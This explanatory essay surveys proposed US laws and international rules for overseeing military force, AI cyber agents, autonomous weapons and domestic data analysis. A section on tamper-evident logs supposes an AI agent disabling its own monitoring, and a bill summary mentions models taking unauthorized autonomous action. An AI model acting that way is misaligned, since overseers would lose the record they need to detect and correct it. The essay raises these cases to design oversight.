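Both war powers proposals would have treated hostilities as continuing despite pauses between strikes, making it harder to argue that each strike starts a new conflict. Neither specified how long a pause must last before hostilities are over. Congress could fix that by, for example, counting all force against the same country or group within 12 months towards one 60-day limit.

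For cyber operations, Congress could require notice once the combined risk of all intrusions under one order reaches a set level. Suppose the level is a 10% chance of a serious unintended effect. If each intrusion carries an independent 0.5% risk, as in the earlier example of 400 intrusions, the agent would reach that level at the 22nd intrusion.

This rule has a flaw, because identical agents may fail together. If all 400 intrusions would fail at once, the chance of any serious effect stays at 0.5% and the military would never have to report. A safer rule would use the expected number of serious effects, which is the number of intrusions multiplied by the risk of each. With the level set at 0.1, the military would have to give notice at the 20th intrusion, whether or not the failures are linked.

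Someone must still decide which acts to count together. A government could issue 20 orders, each for 20 intrusions, and describe them as separate missions. In 2012, the law professor Orin Kerr raised a similar objection to adding up police observations to decide whether a search has taken place. He argued that judges would have to decide how long police may watch someone, which methods to add together and when the count starts again, and that an officer could not know at the time which observation turned lawful watching into a search. Kerr thought legislators were better placed than judges to write such rules.

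### Approve a class of AI system before its first use

Nobody can consult a legislature during an exchange that lasts seconds, so Deeks wants the political decision to come earlier. In a 2020 article on autonomous cyber tools, Deeks urged legislators to acquire enough technical expertise to scrutinize the tools in advance, and urged executives to involve other departments, such as foreign and justice ministries, before the military uses them. In 2023 Deeks proposed a law modelled on the covert action statute. The president would have to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security, and Congress would have to be told.

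Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* takes a similar approach at a lower level. It lists "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting and for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's systems. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each application in writing after tests and a legal review. The defence secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

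The bill would cover the target-ranking programs that the Pentagon's current directive leaves out. But it would require notice only before the "initial operational deployment of a category". After the first agent-run cyber operation, the military could run hundreds more without giving further notice under this bill.

Gillibrand's bill is stricter about autonomous weapons, which it would ban with a few exceptions. Two details would close gaps in the present directive:

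- A weapon would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exception if it had any mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. A drone that needs only a change of policy to choose its own targets would probably fail that test.
- The exception for defence against fast or mass attacks would cover bases and vessels with people on them, but not uncrewed boats.

Responsible Statecraft reports that the defence secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution to use fully autonomous weapons. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told the outlet that he prefers such votes to waivers, which need only a president's determination and a report. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would forbid autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but would let the defence secretary waive the limit in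 extraordinary circumstances.

The Senate committee's draft uses the same phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but explains it more fully. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must keep data on how it selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Realistic testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

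In 2026, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan House bill that aims to keep the decision to kill with people. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens this requirement a great deal, since an officer who watches 50 drones on a screen arguably provides oversight without approving any single attack.

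The House bill's other main rule is stronger: for five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Responsible Statecraft reports that US forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If each check took half an hour (a hypothetical figure), checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The military would have to hire more analysts or strike more slowly. The rule would exempt missile defence, where there is no time for such checks.

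The best objection to advance approval is that the people who approve a system usually want it. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asks what a law achieves if an under secretary such as Emil Michael can approve the riskiest uses. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills strict, but concedes that a determined Pentagon can always bypass Congress.

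### Make permission expire

A president who already has permission can keep it with the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto of a bill revoking it. If the permission expires, the president needs majorities in both chambers to renew it. An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote to the president without changing the definition of hostilities.

H.J.Res. 29 would have limited every authorisation of force to two years. It would also have required each one to name the enemy, the countries and the objectives, and to define when force is no longer necessary. Neither the 2001 authorisation against al-Qaeda nor the 2018 permission for cyber operations against four named countries has an end date.

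An AI system's approval could lapse after a year or whenever the supplier replaces the model. Reviewers would then compare the new version with the last one they approved, and would notice small changes that had added up. This would be burdensome if suppliers release models every few months, because the military would have to repeat its tests or keep using an older model.

Legislators often renew an expiring permission routinely because they fear blame for a lapse. When they do let one lapse, the activity it allowed can continue for a time, as collection under Section 702 has under existing court orders since the law lapsed in June 2026. Safeguards can expire too, as the House bill's check on AI-generated targets would after five years.

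### Keep records that operators cannot change

Reviewing acts afterwards does not slow an operation down, so it suits fast systems better than approving each act beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would require records "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance", covering target data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions. It would also require the hardware and software to be protected against tampering.

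An established method makes a log hard to alter without detection. Software gives each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the previous hash. If anyone changes an old entry, all the later hashes stop matching. The unit that runs the agent could send its latest hash to a congressional committee every day. The hash would reveal nothing about the operation, but if the committee later asked for the full log, its staff could check whether anyone had rewritten it.

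This method cannot reveal an intrusion that nobody recorded. If an agent disabled its own monitoring, the log would have a gap but no inconsistencies. Equipment outside the agent's control would therefore have to make the record.

Reviewers cannot read everything, but they can check a random sample. Suppose 10 of the agent's 400 intrusions broke its rules. If reviewers examine 20 intrusions, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If they examine 60, the chance is about 81%.

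Who does the auditing matters as much as the log. The HALO Act would let Pentagon staff with the necessary clearance audit systems, but not outsiders. In Britain, an outside body led by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers. The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

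Gillibrand's bill would also require companies that supply AI to report concerning behaviour by a model, including "unauthorized autonomous action", within seven days of discovering it. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Because the supplier's deadline runs from discovery, a supplier that takes two months to notice a problem could still report on time.

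The strongest objection to detailed records is that they would be valuable to foreign spies, who could learn from them every network the military had entered. Reviewing a strike afterwards also cannot undo it.

### Regulate analysis as well as collection

Section 6 of Gillibrand's bill is the most detailed of the current proposals on this point. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to "query, correlate, analyze" or otherwise handle information about Americans in the United States for certain purposes, including matching a person across datasets, mapping someone's routine or contacts, assigning a risk score and building a dossier. The ban would apply however the Pentagon got the data, so it would cover combining purchased, public and camera data, a practice that no general search rule now covers.

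The text makes an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a "lawful and documented predicate", meaning a recorded reason, but leaves some doubt about which items on the list the exception covers. The exception follows the last item, which concerns choosing people for investigation, but a government lawyer could argue that it applies to the whole list.

Another clause would forbid using AI on public or purchased data "for the primary purpose of circumventing" existing protections. An agency could argue that its primary purpose was counterterrorism. A further exception would let the Pentagon use AI against a specific and credible threat to its staff or bases, so it might still compile files on people who protest outside a base.

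The Senate committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to Liang. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. All these limits apply to the military, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not to the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose use of such tools is better documented.

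The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would cover those agencies by barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Act would have kept the phone locations out of the protest files, but agencies could still have matched posts, property records and street camera footage.

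Critics of limits on analysis can point out that agencies find fraud, foreign agents and missing people by matching records. A rule that depends on a search's purpose is also hard to enforce, because the same search can serve both lawful and unlawful purposes. Queries are harder for outsiders to check than purchases, because a purchase appears in a contract while a query is recorded only in the agency's own logs.

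### Testing the proposals on three cases

The table applies each proposal to the earlier examples: 40 drone strikes in 100 days, an AI agent that enters 400 foreign networks, and Pentagon files on 100,000 people, built partly from purchased data. It assumes that officials obey the new rule.

| Change | Review of the 40 strikes? | Review of the 400 intrusions? | Review of the 100,000 files? | Main cost |
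|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure harm to the target | Yes, before the first strike | Yes under H.J.Res. 29 if they count as cyber attacks, less clearly under narrower texts | No | Slower action and less secrecy |
| Count the whole campaign | Yes, under a single time limit | Yes, once the combined risk is high enough | Only if the law also adds up observations of a person | Few reports, but constant tallying |
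| Approve AI systems first | Only if AI helps choose or attack targets | Yes, but perhaps only before the first such operation | Yes, if the list includes domestic profiling | Months of testing before first use |
| Make permission expire | At renewal | At renewal | At renewal | Little delay until a lapse interrupts an operation |
| Keep records for outsiders | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | A large secret archive to protect |
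| Regulate analysis | No | No | Yes, before the agency joins the data | Slower investigations |

No single change would require advance review in all three cases. Requiring approval of AI systems comes closest, but it would not cover a drone campaign where people fly the aircraft and choose every target. The simplest combination would define hostilities by harm, limit data analysis, and require protected records for cyber operations.

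The number of reports depends on what triggers them. Reporting each of the 40 strikes separately would produce 40 reports, while H.J.Res. 29, which requires an update at least every 30 days, would produce about four over the same 100 days. Reporting each intrusion would produce 400 in six months, which committee staff could hardly read carefully. Requiring a warrant for each of the 100,000 files would be a far heavier burden, occupying about 25 judges full time for a year at half an hour per application. That burden might be useful, since it would force the agency to choose whom it needs to investigate.

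### Proposals for international law

Governments could publish how they would add up small attacks. France and Ducheine both accept that such attacks can be counted together, but neither says what total would be grave. A state could announce, for example, that it will combine all sabotage it attributes to one government within 12 months and treat a certain number of deaths or days without power as grave. An attacker would then know how far it could go. The state would also lose credibility if it did nothing after an attacker reached the total.

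Collective countermeasures would help small states that lack the means to respond alone. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim. France rejected that view the same year, and in 2022 Canada found too little state practice to support it. Collective countermeasures would allow a stronger response without permitting force, but more governments would act on evidence they had not gathered themselves. Allies would also need to share a single limit, because ten states that each respond in proportion could together do ten times the original harm.

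The Vienna Document requires European states to give notice of large military exercises. A new version could require notice when an exercise involves more than a set number of armed uncrewed vehicles and aircraft, whoever or whatever controls them. Inspectors would only have to count machines, not verify how autonomous their software is. But a simple count would treat a hand-held drone like a large jet, so the limit should probably depend on range and explosive load. NATO members and partners proposed lower thresholds for exercises in 2019, but Russia would not negotiate on them, and a rule about drones would face the same obstacle.

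The riskiest proposal is to lower the threshold for an armed attack. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended the lower American threshold in 2004. He argued, in a good description of sub-threshold action, that requiring an armed attack to be grave encourages a series of small attacks, because the attacker can expect no forceful reply.

But the UN Charter already bans small attacks as uses of force, so a lower threshold would only give more victims a right to reply with force, and their allies a right to join them. Suppose states use force against one another 100 times a year, and five of those uses are grave. The present rule permits force in reply to those five, and the lower threshold would permit it in reply to all 100, subject to necessity and proportionality. If victims blamed the wrong state 10% of the time, the number of mistaken attacks that could follow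 would rise from one every two years to ten a year. AI agents could make this worse by increasing the number of small incidents and making them harder to trace.

### Precise or vague thresholds?

When a threshold is precise, people can work out how to stay just below it. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise when 13,000 would have required them to invite observers, and on the sixtieth day President Trump declared that hostilities with Iran were over. If the threshold is vague, the government can choose a convenient reading, as American lawyers have done with "hostilities". The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly open to interpretation, and González calls the word "appropriate" a loophole.

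Banking law has a partial answer. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers made several deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. Banks now have to add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. The ban on splitting lets the law keep a clear threshold for honest customers while still covering people who try to exploit it.

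Congress could set a fixed limit on the number of days or strikes, count all action against the same opponent toward it, and forbid officials to divide a campaign to avoid it. Random checks of operations below the limit would also reduce the benefit of staying just under it. A private report to a committee is much less of a burden than a delayed operation, so the threshold for reporting should be lower and more precise than the threshold for approval.

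The banking rule works partly because the customer doesn't control its enforcement. The bank files the report, and a prosecutor can charge the customer. But when a government splits up a campaign, it holds the records itself, and its own Justice Department decides whether anyone broke the law.

### Who would enforce a new definition?

Even a perfect definition of hostilities would not have ended the war with Iran, because the obstacle was enforcement. President Trump accepted that hostilities had begun, and the war was still going on nearly nine months later.

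H.J.Res. 29 would have let any member of Congress sue, barred judges from dismissing the case as a political question, and required them to order the president to withdraw the forces if they found a violation. But Congress cannot give its members a right to sue that the Constitution does not allow. Although a 1996 law expressly let members challenge the president's new power to cancel individual spending items, the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six of them had no standing to sue. In 2000 a federal appeals court relied on that ruling when it dismissed a suit by members over the bombing of Yugoslavia.

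Congress's control of funding has worked better. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have cut off funds for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override the veto. Legislators then threatened to attach the ban to other bills the government needed. A president who vetoes such a bill also loses the rest of the money in it. Nixon accepted a compromise that ended the bombing on 15 August.

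H.J.Res. 29 would have automatically banned funding once its 30 days ran out. Officials who knowingly spend money without an appropriation can already face prison under the Antideficiency Act, although it appears that nobody has ever been prosecuted under it. A funding ban also works less well against cheap operations. An air war needs new munitions and fuel, while a cyber campaign run by AI agents might continue on an existing software contract.

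Congress may soon test this approach again. The year-end package under negotiation could block funds for offensive military operations against Iran while paying to replace the munitions the Pentagon has used up. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Senate Republicans were increasingly open to the idea, but it was unclear whether President Trump and House Republicans would agree. If the ban passes, government lawyers will have to decide what counts as "offensive". Unless Congress defines "offensive" in the bill, they could easily classify a drone as defensive if it fires only after its software detects an attack.
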